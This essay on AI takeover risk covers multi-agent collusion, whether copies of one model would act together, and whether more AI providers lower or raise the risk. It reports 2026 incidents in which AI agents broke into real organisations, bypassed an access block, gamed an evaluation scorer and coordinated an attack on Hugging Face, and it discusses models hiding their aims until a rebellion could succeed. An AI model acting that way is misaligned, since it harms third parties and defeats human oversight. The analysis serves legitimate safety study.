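An agent that chose its moment well and avoided an early shutdown would still be a long way from a takeover. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes one step in which AI systems seek power in ways that together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, and a separate, later step in which the problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.

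Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, lists what misaligned AI systems might need to take over, including computers, money, secrecy and a way to make people work for them or to operate without human workers. Each can be hard to get, especially when people use their own AI systems as a defense. Reliance on AI removes one of these obstacles, because an AI system can more easily control a factory or power grid that runs automatically than one that needs human workers, who can walk out.

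Many misaligned AI systems could leave people powerless even while competing with one another, without any one of them conquering the world. Carlsmith points out that humans similarly control the fate of chimpanzees, though no one person or institution rules over them.

Carlsmith thinks people might well correct such failures before they reached this scale. Weaker systems are likely to misbehave first, and they are easier to stop. Each serious incident could also lead to recalls, laws or international agreements. He cites nuclear power, which countries such as the United States cut back, perhaps too much, after well-known accidents.

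Efforts to correct AI misbehaviour could fail if AI improved too quickly for people to learn from incidents, or if careful companies lost business to reckless ones. They could also hide the misbehaviour. Christiano describes a system that gets a low score in training for damaging a server. The system might learn to leave servers alone, or to misbehave only when nobody can give it a low score afterwards. Both lessons would produce the same behaviour in most tests, and Christiano doesn't know which one the system would learn.

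Carlsmith adds that a misaligned system might behave well for years after deployment, until failures elsewhere had disrupted society enough to make rebellion worthwhile. This is close to Christiano's argument, but Carlsmith treats it as one of several possible routes to catastrophe. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and in 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent. The original figure, which he called highly unstable, covers his whole argument, including routes that don't depend on a few providers.

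### Intrusions and pauses in 2026

In 2026 AI agents entered other organisations' computers without permission. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, which led Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, counts six affected runs, or about one in 23,500.

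The models were doing exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target and broke into a real company with the same name. It took passwords and other credentials, and opened a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026), this was the only case in which a model continued its attack after concluding that the target was probably real.

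Another model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose malware scanner automatically installed and examined new packages. The model obtained the company's credentials through the scanner and used them to gain further access. This shows that an attacker can use an automatic defence as a way in if they can predict what it will do. As far as anyone has reported, the scanner didn't run on Claude, so this isn't an example of a model disabling its own monitor.

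Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic found no evidence that any of the models was "pursuing a goal of its own". They were trying to complete the exercise, and mostly wrongly believed that everything around them was part of it. A third model stopped when it recognised it had reached a real system. This is Anthropic's account of its own products, but it fits what the models did. They tried to get the hidden data, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they tried to keep their access for later use.

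In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine, not taking a test of hacking ability. On 18 June, a statistics website run by Medicare, the national health insurer, blocked its access to some information. The agent got round the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patient records, and the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

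The delay in discovering the Medicare intrusion is more worrying than the damage. The government's systems didn't detect it, and OpenAI didn't notify the government until 10 September, 12 weeks later, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Anthropic didn't discover its earliest incident, from April, until late July. An agent trying to hide might have stayed undetected for longer.

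These cases are good evidence that AI agents can get past real defences and that their developers may not notice for months. They are much weaker evidence for the rest of the argument, because none of the intrusions exploited a customer's reliance on a provider and human hackers could have done the same things. The reported damage is also far less than Carlsmith's trillion dollars.

Developers can also still stop their systems, at least when stopping causes little disruption. Anthropic halted its cybersecurity evaluations on suspicion on 23 July, the day before it identified the three incidents. That fits the shutdown formula, because a pause in testing does a company little harm and leaves its customers' services running. The government-ordered shutdown of Fable 5 in June was also quick, but customers had barely begun to rely on that model. Stopping takes longer once customers depend on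 a system. A federal agency that needs the full six months of President Trump's phase-out to leave Anthropic would struggle to act on a 1 per cent suspicion.

In February 2023 Christiano thought that people would probably be all right even if every system trained with deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, turned against them at once. Organisations have since handed much more work to AI, so his judgement may need revising, but the 2026 cases don't overturn it. A takeover would require many systems to act together, and neither the intrusions during Anthropic's tests nor the one at Medicare depended on that.

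## Whether copies of one model would act together

A hospital, a bank and a ministry may run instances of the same model, but the instances do different work and normally have no contact with one another. Even if the model is misaligned, its instances would have to pursue compatible goals and act at about the same time to take over, without any giving the others away. Human conspirators often fail at this. Some researchers think copies of one model could do it easily, while others think people can arrange AI systems so that they don't conspire.

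### The argument from sameness

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the first very advanced AI systems would probably be so alike that either all or none of them would be safe. He reasoned that because a model costs much more to train than to run, a company that has one would adapt copies of it to new jobs instead of training new ones, and most other organisations would rent it instead of building a rival. Those that did build one, such as a government that didn't want to rely on a foreign supplier, would probably copy the method that had worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build the next, which might then inherit its flaws. Reckless developers would eventually be able to afford a similar system, but Hubinger expected them to be too far behind by then to matter much.

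The argument therefore depends on there being few AI designs, but not on there being few companies. Hubinger thought that AI systems could still be basically the same even if many organisations ran them and progress was slow.

If he is right, people can't count on trustworthy AI systems to hold back misaligned ones, because the two kinds are unlikely to exist at the same time. Misaligned systems could also cooperate easily, since they would have a similar structure or even the same weights. They could all behave well until a joint rebellion was likely to succeed permanently, so no smaller, failed attempt would warn people. The outcome would then depend almost entirely on whether the first system was safe.

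One supporter of the forecast pointed out that rivals in the same era tend to build similar machines, as with the fighter planes of the Second World War, which differed only in detail. Others were less sure, because the Manhattan Project developed two different atomic bomb designs at once when nobody knew which would work better. How similar the machines seem also depends on how broad a category is considered, since vehicles as a whole vary much more than fighter planes do.

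Most organisations now rent a leading model instead of training their own, as Hubinger expected. But providers replace their models every few months, so at any time customers are using several generations of models from several companies. These models may be less alike than copies of a single one.

### How alike their goals would be

In the discussion that followed, one critic agreed that future systems would share their algorithms but expected them to differ in their fine-tuning. A hospital's version of a model, fine-tuned on referrals, might turn out aligned while a bank's version of the same model did not. Hubinger replied that once a model is general enough to do both jobs, fine-tuning mostly tells it which one to do, and doesn't change whether it is really trying to do the job or has some other aim. His reply depends on an advanced model having a fairly coherent goal of its own, and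 he said he was quite uncertain about that.

A later experiment gives each side some support. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed everything except plain number sequences, then trained a "student" model on what was left. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. In another test, the researchers used a teacher they had made misaligned by fine-tuning. Students trained on its numbers gave misaligned answers almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of an ordinary teacher.

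The traits generally didn't pass to a student built on a different base model. Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same weights, a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs will not move the student away from the teacher, and will usually move it closer. This supports Hubinger's expectation that flaws can spread within a family of models, even through data that look harmless. But the misaligned teacher had the same base as well-behaved models, and modest fine-tuning was enough to make it behave differently from them, as the critic had expected.

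Copies can also have the same goal and still conflict. The critic noted that humans are structurally very similar yet often fail to cooperate, and that even identical systems can clash if each has goals about itself. For example, two copies of a trading program have compatible goals if both aim to make money for the bank, but they are competitors if each aims to grow its own account. Philosophers call goals about oneself indexical, because "I" and "my" refer to something different for each copy. Hubinger expected AI systems to have some such goals, but thought copies would cooperate on them fairly well.

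Participants disagreed more sharply about models from separate training runs. One participant expected faulty training to produce more or less random goals, which two such models would be unlikely to share. Hubinger expected the same training methods to go wrong in the same way each time, because training favours goals that are simpler than the intended one but close to it.

### Whether small failures would come first

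Hubinger's claim that there would be no warning led to the longest exchange. The critic suggested several ways people might find out in time. A misaligned system might be too clumsy to hide what it was doing, or it might face replacement and make a desperate attempt with poor odds. Researchers might demonstrate its deception, or another AI system might expose it. The critic thought that similarity between the systems made only exposure by another AI less likely.

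Hubinger replied that it also discourages desperate attempts. The formula for when acting is worthwhile shows why. In the earlier example, compliance was worth 50 to the agent, so it needed a chance of success above 50 per cent. If a model's provider is about to retire it and its successor will have different goals, compliance might be worth only 10, and any chance above 10 per cent would be enough. If the successor will share its goals, compliance keeps its value and the model does better to wait. This reasoning holds only if the model cares about what happens in the world and not about its own survival.

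Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "warning". The critic included the discovery of a deceptive model in a laboratory, whereas Hubinger counted only real harm by a model already in use.

The critic also suspected that Hubinger was assuming a sudden jump in ability, from systems that can barely deceive anyone to systems that can carry out a coordinated betrayal. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, argued that no jump is necessary, because deceiving people, judging whether a takeover would work, and taking over the world are separate abilities that could all improve gradually. But if AI systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take over, they will wait until they are likely to win, and their first attempt will succeed. He compared them to a ship's crew planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until enough of them have turned against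 the captain.

The critic accepted this for attempts to take over the world but expected lesser crimes first, since people deceive one another for small gains all the time. Kokotajlo doubted that an AI system would gain much from such a crime, because its owners would shut it down. The critic roughly estimated a 90 per cent chance of an incident comparable to embezzlement, a 60 per cent chance of a major one such as the destruction of a building, and a 20 per cent chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. These estimates assume gradual progress and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems could do the damage in question. Kokotajlo agreed that minor incidents were likely but thought they would make institutions only moderately more careful.

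### Cooperation without communication

Copies might be able to cooperate without communicating. Suppose two instances of the same program play the prisoner's dilemma once, with no contact. Each must either cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting scores higher whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two strangers who reason this way both defect and get 1 point each.

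If the program has no random element and both instances receive the same input, they must make the same choice, so neither can get 5 or 0. Both get 3 if the program cooperates and 1 if it defects.

Philosophers disagree about whether this gives an instance a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory recommends whatever act has the best effects, and since neither instance's choice affects the other's, it still recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory also counts what a choice reveals. An instance that cooperates learns that its copy is cooperating too, so this theory recommends cooperating. Being copies therefore doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two copies that both follow causal decision theory will reliably defect.

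Copies of a language model are not exact twins in this sense, since their answers vary at random and they receive different inputs. Let q be the chance that the other instance makes the same choice. By evidential reasoning, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q, for defecting, so cooperating is better when q is above 5/7, about 71 per cent. Two instances reading the same document might well meet that threshold, but the hospital's instance and the bank's might not, since they have seen nothing in common for months. A rebellion would also require the copies to agree on when to act, and each might judge that differently.

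Experiments on today's models don't show a reliable preference for copies. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had language models play a repeated game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot. They told some models that the other players were AI agents, and told others that they were playing against themselves. The models told they were playing against themselves contributed more in some versions of the game and less in others.

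### Whether people could prevent collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that people could use several AI systems to check one another even if they trusted none of them. He was replying to a common view among safety researchers that highly capable systems would inevitably collude against their users.

Drexler argues that collusion is easiest when a few similar systems can communicate freely, observe each other's actions over many rounds, and succeed even if some refuse to take part. Designers can reverse each of these conditions. They can train systems differently and give them opposing jobs, with some proposing solutions and others rewarded for finding faults. They can also restrict which systems communicate with each other and give each one only the information it needs. Drexler thought developers would want most of this anyway, because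 a variety of proposals and critics produces better answers.

Suppose ten systems review a dangerous plan, and each has a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. If all ten are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 20 per cent. Drexler accepted that copies would give the same deceptive answer to the same question, and recommended treating any number of them as a single source.

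Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI risk, replied that it is hubris to expect to outwit twenty entities much smarter than oneself. He argued that they will find a way to cooperate if all of them would gain from it. They wouldn't need similar goals or secret communication, because each could predict how the others reason and cooperate with those it expected to do the same. He thought humans couldn't take part, because they can't predict the AI systems well enough. Yudkowsky accepted that developers could keep weaker systems from cooperating, but he didn't see how such systems could protect the world from the stronger ones that would soon follow.

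Drexler answered that showing no arrangement could work would take something like a mathematical proof, whereas he needed only one that works. Weaker systems could also help people build up their defences before stronger systems arrived. Another participant questioned why AI systems with unrelated goals should side with one another, since each could just as well ally with humans against the rest.

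Both positions depend on how capable the systems are. Yudkowsky's argument concerns minds that can predict one another in detail, which nobody has built. Drexler's requires systems that really differ. Rival models tend to make the same mistakes, which suggests that buying from several companies would not be enough to get that difference.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, many copies cooperated against their developer's wishes. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the exercises cannot be solved in the intended way. Agents given these exercises looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a software service they all used.

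The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, sent two staff to OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety group. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report.

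Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to private records and code. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were instances of one research model that OpenAI had not released. The rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public.

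According to METR, the agents were mostly trying to find out how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours they had worked out the answers to their exercises, but they concluded that a scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. They were trying to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. But OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. Hundreds of instances had drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same research paper and spent days acting on it.

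An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Sixty-six also wanted passwords or computers that the group could share. Wanting shared passwords or computers is closer to the influence-seeking that Christiano described, although the agents seem to have wanted them mainly to help with their exercises.

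### What held the group together

Many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own exercises, and some volunteered for experiments that would inform the others but would probably ruin their own chances. METR noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the group's work without contributing. This is some evidence against the idea that copies' goals about themselves would stop them from acting together.

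But the sacrifices were often small, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated until others persuaded it. Another cancelled a risky experiment minutes before finishing, because it might have failed its own exercise. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain their behaviour better than their being copies. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol also worked with instances of the research model, so cooperation didn't require identical weights.

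Some signs suggest that copies think alike without being in contact. Agents independently had the idea of a message board, and later of personal mailboxes. They also understood messages that looked too short to make sense, which METR suggests may be because the sender and the reader were similar models doing similar work. But having the same idea was not enough to coordinate. No agent wrote to the first mailbox, and another agent tried to use a mailbox that its intended recipient had never set up. Mailboxes became common only after agents had seen one another use them.

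The large projects depended on messages and organisers. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The agents also had problems familiar from human groups. They overwrote one another's work, and one announced a risky plan but allowed only about 40 seconds for objections. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages so that others could check who had written them, which suggests that the copies did not trust each other automatically.

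### Refusals and reports

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90 per cent of them joined in. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One wrote in its reasoning: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. In another case, an agent asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this on ethical grounds, and the first obeyed.

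An automated search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none that had tried. If 1,200 agents had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of alerting a human, the chance that none would do so would have been about 1 in 170,000. So each agent was either very unlikely to report the others or likely to decide as they did. The agents also had no obvious way to contact anyone, so a clear reporting channel might have changed the result. Even so, it would be unwise to count on one of a thousand copies to report the others.

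The attack is consistent with Drexler's argument, because it met most of his conditions for easy collusion. The agents were similar, had similar exercises and could communicate, and one agent's refusal didn't stop the others. But OpenAI had meant to keep them apart and failed, so restricting communication is harder in practice than it sounds.

The records were far too long for people to read in the time available, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, even though it was one of the two models involved and was therefore checking its own copies. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was examining. For example, when an agent had sent Hugging Face malicious code under a misleading description, one instance doing the analysis suggested that this was less worrying because the other agents had approved it. METR didn't catch the model lying but couldn't rule it out, and most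 of the detailed findings depend on the model's analysis.

### How much of a warning it was

The attack shows that hundreds of instances of one model can organise themselves quickly without anyone asking them to. It is weaker evidence that instances spread across hospitals, banks and ministries would do the same, because these agents worked for a single company, ran at the same time and shared a service they could communicate through. They were also easy to stop. Most of them, including all the main organisers, ended abruptly early on 12 July, probably because of something outside their control, and Hugging Face locked out the others the next day.

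Hubinger had predicted that models that hide their aims until they can win would give no warning. These agents were not such models. They went to great lengths to fool a scorer but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. The attack is the kind of lesser failure that his critic expected, but a more patient model might not have produced one. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a blog post by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and suggests that it might be the last.

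There had been earlier warnings. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by the Redwood researcher on the team, reports that OpenAI's own presentation on the incident dated its agents' use of unauthorised message boards to May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the shared software service caused an outage, and OpenAI began a security investigation. It paused some evaluations, worked on the weakness that had given agents administrator access, and replaced the service with a fresh copy, which erased the agents' messages. It allowed experiments to resume on 7 July, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving each other messages again.

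## Whether more providers would make a takeover harder

If copies of one model might act together, an obvious precaution is to divide the work among models from several providers. A misaligned model from one company would have access to a hospital's systems, for example, but not to a bank's or a ministry's. But adding providers also adds companies that could build a misaligned model. Whether this makes a takeover less likely overall depends mainly on how many models would have to be misaligned for a takeover to succeed.

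### How many models must go wrong

Suppose each provider's model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, and a takeover follows whenever enough models are. With one provider, the risk is 10 per cent. With five providers whose models go wrong independently, the chance that at least one is misaligned is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41.

If a single misaligned model is enough, the four extra providers have roughly quadrupled the risk. If a takeover requires three, the risk is the chance that three or more of the five are misaligned:

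10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086.

That is about 0.9 per cent, less than a tenth of the risk with one provider.

However, models from different companies may not be misaligned independently of each other. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that if any of the five models is misaligned, all of them are. Each risk is then halfway between 10 per cent and the figure for independent models.

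| Misaligned models a takeover requires | Five independent providers | Five providers with a 50 per cent chance of a shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 25% |
| Two | 8.1% | 9.1% |
| Three | 0.9% | 5.4% |

These numbers are hypothetical and only illustrate the logic. Nobody knows how likely a model is to be misaligned, and a misaligned model might never attempt a takeover.

A shared fate moves every figure towards the 10 per cent of a single provider, so the choice between one provider and five matters less, but the safer option stays the same. On these numbers, if it is unclear whether a takeover requires one model or three, five providers are safer when the chance that one is enough is below about 23 per cent. That threshold doesn't depend on how likely a shared fate is.

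### When one misaligned model is enough

A single misaligned model could cause a catastrophe if attack is much easier than defence. If it helped to release an engineered disease, well-behaved models elsewhere could help to develop a vaccine, but people would still need time to make and distribute it. When attack has this advantage, each additional developer increases the chance that someone builds a disastrous AI system.

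Good intentions don't remove this problem, because even responsible developers will disagree about what is safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may therefore determine the outcome, an effect called the unilateralist's curse. If five companies could all build the same dangerous system, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one would go ahead is again 41 per cent. The paper cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people). But a programme generally adds to this risk only if it can build something powerful, and the survey's count doesn't show how many could.

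A single model could also be enough for a takeover if it were far more capable than the rest. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a point at which the first project to build AGI determines what happens next for the world. That project could choose whether to share its power. How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves and how concentrated the progress is. The leading companies are close together now, but AI that did most AI research could widen the gap between them. If research ran ten times as fast, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

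If only the leading company's model could take over, the risk of a takeover is that company's own 10 per cent, whether it has four rivals or none. Rivals add to the risk only if they make the leader less careful, or if several companies hold a commanding lead at different times.

### When rivals get in the way

A takeover would require several misaligned models if well-behaved ones could detect or resist a single misaligned one. A misaligned model at one of five equal providers would also start with only about a fifth of the deployments that a sole provider's model would have, though that might still be plenty. In Davidson's example, a coup succeeds with 10 per cent of an army's AI systems because the other 90 per cent do nothing. The number of misaligned models needed for a takeover therefore depends partly on what people train the other systems to do in a crisis.

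Misaligned systems might also obstruct one another. If a system is trying to use all the world's resources for one purpose, an AI system with a different purpose is as much a threat to it as people are. Even an updated version of the same model could be a threat if its developers had changed its goals.

Such a system can't simply wait until it is strong enough, because it may gain rivals faster than it gains strength. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of overpowering people today and that this chance doubles every year, but that it must also defeat every other system competing to take over, all equally strong. If the number of competitors, counting itself, starts at one and grows by half each year, its overall chance after three years is 8 per cent divided by 3.4, or about 2.4 per cent, so waiting has improved its odds. If the number triples each year, its chance falls to 8 per cent divided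 by 27, or about 0.3 per cent, so it would do better to attack at once, even though it would almost certainly fail.

If new rivals appeared that quickly, people would probably see a series of failed attacks, which would warn them. Misaligned systems would also have a reason to expose one another, because doing so would remove a competitor and earn people's trust. If one came close to taking over, the others might side with people to stop it.

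However, AI systems with opposed goals could strike a bargain, for example by dividing resources according to their strength. States often fail to make such deals because they can't verify each other's strength or trust each other's promises. AI systems that could inspect each other's code might do better, although nobody has shown that they could make a binding agreement. The expectation of conflict also depends on the systems wanting everything, and systems with more modest goals would have less to fight over. Instances of two different OpenAI models worked together in the Hugging Face attack. People might also not survive a conflict between AI systems.

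### How independent the providers would be

Having several providers offers little protection against a takeover if the same conditions would make all their models misaligned. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2026) examines a similar problem within a single AI system. Developers increasingly rely on several layers of protection, expecting one to hold if another fails, but layers that always fail together protect no better than a single layer.

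Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques are easy to apply to today's models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. The second technique is a variant in which another AI system rates the answers according to written principles. The third, weak-to-strong generalisation, uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor.

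According to Dung and Mai, all three could fail in the same five conditions:

- AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Narrow extra training, such as teaching a model to write insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated areas.
- Judging a piece of work turns out to be about as hard as doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

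Some of these conditions would affect rival companies together. For instance, if judging advanced work is as hard as doing it, every company that trains its models on ratings has the same problem. But extra training that happens to go wrong might affect only one company. Five providers are therefore likely to be less independent than their separate staff and offices make them appear, though they wouldn't necessarily all fail together.

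Providers could become more independent by using different techniques. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Dung and Mai think this could expose a model that is pretending to be aligned, but it could fail if the debaters colluded. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It doesn't depend on preventing collusion, but it could miss a model that became deceptive early on. Dung and Mai rate dangerous behaviour in new situations as the only condition that could defeat both techniques.

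Some alternatives would make AI systems less capable or more expensive. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai doubt that private companies would accept these drawbacks, because they would risk falling behind. Competition may therefore push providers towards the same cheap techniques, reducing the independence that makes having several providers worthwhile.

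The ratings are judgements, not experimental results, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. Their table and text are also inconsistent in places. For example, they rate one technique, in which a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AI systems, as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but warn of both in the text.

### A proposal for competing AI systems

Some researchers want to make diversity among AI systems the main defence. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues argue in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI systems. They propose a varied population of systems with partly overlapping goals, which would compete, cooperate and counterbalance any that became harmful. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over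 control in AI development* (2026) compares this to a natural ecosystem, where diversity brings resilience.

Their impossibility proof builds on the halting problem, Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Such a proof rules out a method that works for every system, but engineers may still be able to prove something about one particular system or make its failure very unlikely. The proposal doesn't depend on the proof, because anyone who thinks some models will be misaligned in practice has a reason to ask whether other models could hold them back.

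To test the idea, Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues ran ten ethical debates among language models, on subjects such as euthanasia and the exploitation of the Earth, and analysed 1,029 comments. In one set-up, a human expert tried to provoke commercial models, including ChatGPT and Claude, into extreme positions. In the other, the researchers assigned two openly available models to provoke other open models. They tracked changes in the meaning, tone and complexity of each model's comments, and counted a large enough change as a shift of opinion.

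The commercial models seldom changed their views, which covered a narrow range, while the open models changed theirs often, mostly under the influence of the two provocateurs, and produced more than 12 clusters of ideas. This shows that some models can influence others in a debate without central control. King's College London describes the open group as more resilient because it was less likely to settle on a single harmful opinion.

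Yet the open models' flexibility could also be a weakness. The provocateurs argued for subversive positions and got other models to accept or tolerate some of them, so a harmful system might spread its views in the same way. The comparison between the groups is hard to interpret because a person provoked one and AI models provoked the other. The researchers measured what models wrote and did not report a test in which systems stopped another from seizing resources or disabling its monitor, which the proposal depends on.

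The proposal's mathematical argument also depends on independence. The researchers' preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), claims that the chance of all agents becoming harmful at once falls exponentially as their number grows, provided that they are independent and have unrelated objectives. For five models with a 10 per cent chance each, it would be 1 in 100,000. If there were a 50 per cent chance that a single outcome, still 10 per cent likely to be harmful, applied to all five, it would be about 1 in 20. Even the lower figure would offer little reassurance if one harmful agent were enough for a takeover, because it is the chance that all five become harmful.

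### Whether more competitors means less care

So far we have assumed that each model has the same 10 per cent chance of being misaligned, however many providers there are. The strongest reason to doubt this is that companies may take less care over safety when they are racing each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. Each of n teams has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill level minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

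A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. The cost is an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two balance:

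se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

with s capped at 1. The gain from cutting safety doesn't depend on the number of teams, but the cost shrinks as teams join, because each is less likely to be the one whose AI causes the disaster. If μ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity removes the risk entirely with two teams, but leaves it at 60 per cent with five.

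More teams can also reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own skill, the skilled teams can be careful and only the weak ones take risks with safety. With many teams, a weak one is unlikely to win. When e is 0.5 and μ is 5, so that skill matters much more than skimping on safety, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five. When μ is only 1, the same increase in teams raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent.

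Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team that takes every precaution runs no risk. A project with no rivals would then be perfectly safe, whereas in the earlier example it has a 10 per cent chance of building a misaligned model. They also assume that only the winner's AI matters, so rivals can make the winner careless but can't restrain its AI afterwards.

The two calculations can be combined. If a takeover requires three of five independent models, racing would have to raise each model's chance of misalignment from 10 to about 25 per cent to make five providers as dangerous as one careful provider. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the five models are either all aligned or all misaligned, a rise to between 16 and 17 per cent would be enough.

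Laboratory games suggest who is most likely to take risks. In the game used in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), each company chooses safe or unsafe development in every round. Safe development moves it forward one step at a cost, while unsafe development moves it one and a half steps and adds to its risk of a setback. The race ends after a hidden number of rounds. The leader wins a prize, but only the leader faces the risk it has accumulated. A company one step behind can therefore draw level in two rounds by developing unsafely while its rival develops safely, and it risks a setback only if it finishes in front.

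*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that falling behind led human participants to choose unsafe development. If companies behave similarly, a race among five is worrying because several are always behind. But participants in a game don't face the lawsuits, regulators or public anger that a company might, so the experiment is better evidence of the temptation to neglect safety than of what companies would do.

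Competition can also make developers more careful. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that rivals have a reason to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They may also build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer. Governments could restrain a race among several companies by regulating them, and teams inside a single project might still race one another.

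Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is unclear whether merging American projects would slow the race with China. If pooling computer chips gave the merged project a longer lead, it would have time to pause later, when safety work mattered most. But China might centralise its own work in response, bureaucracy might slow the American project, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China might find it hard to approve a pause.

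### Oversight and theft

A single project would be easier to inspect, and stopping it would take one decision instead of five. But inspectors might lose some help from employees of rival companies, who have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. A sole project would have no rivals in its own country.

A single project would also give thieves fewer targets. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the provider's safeguards, so each theft could add another careless or hostile user. If five companies each had an independent 5 per cent chance of having their weights stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 23 per cent. A single project would be less likely to suffer a theft even if its chance were 20 per cent.

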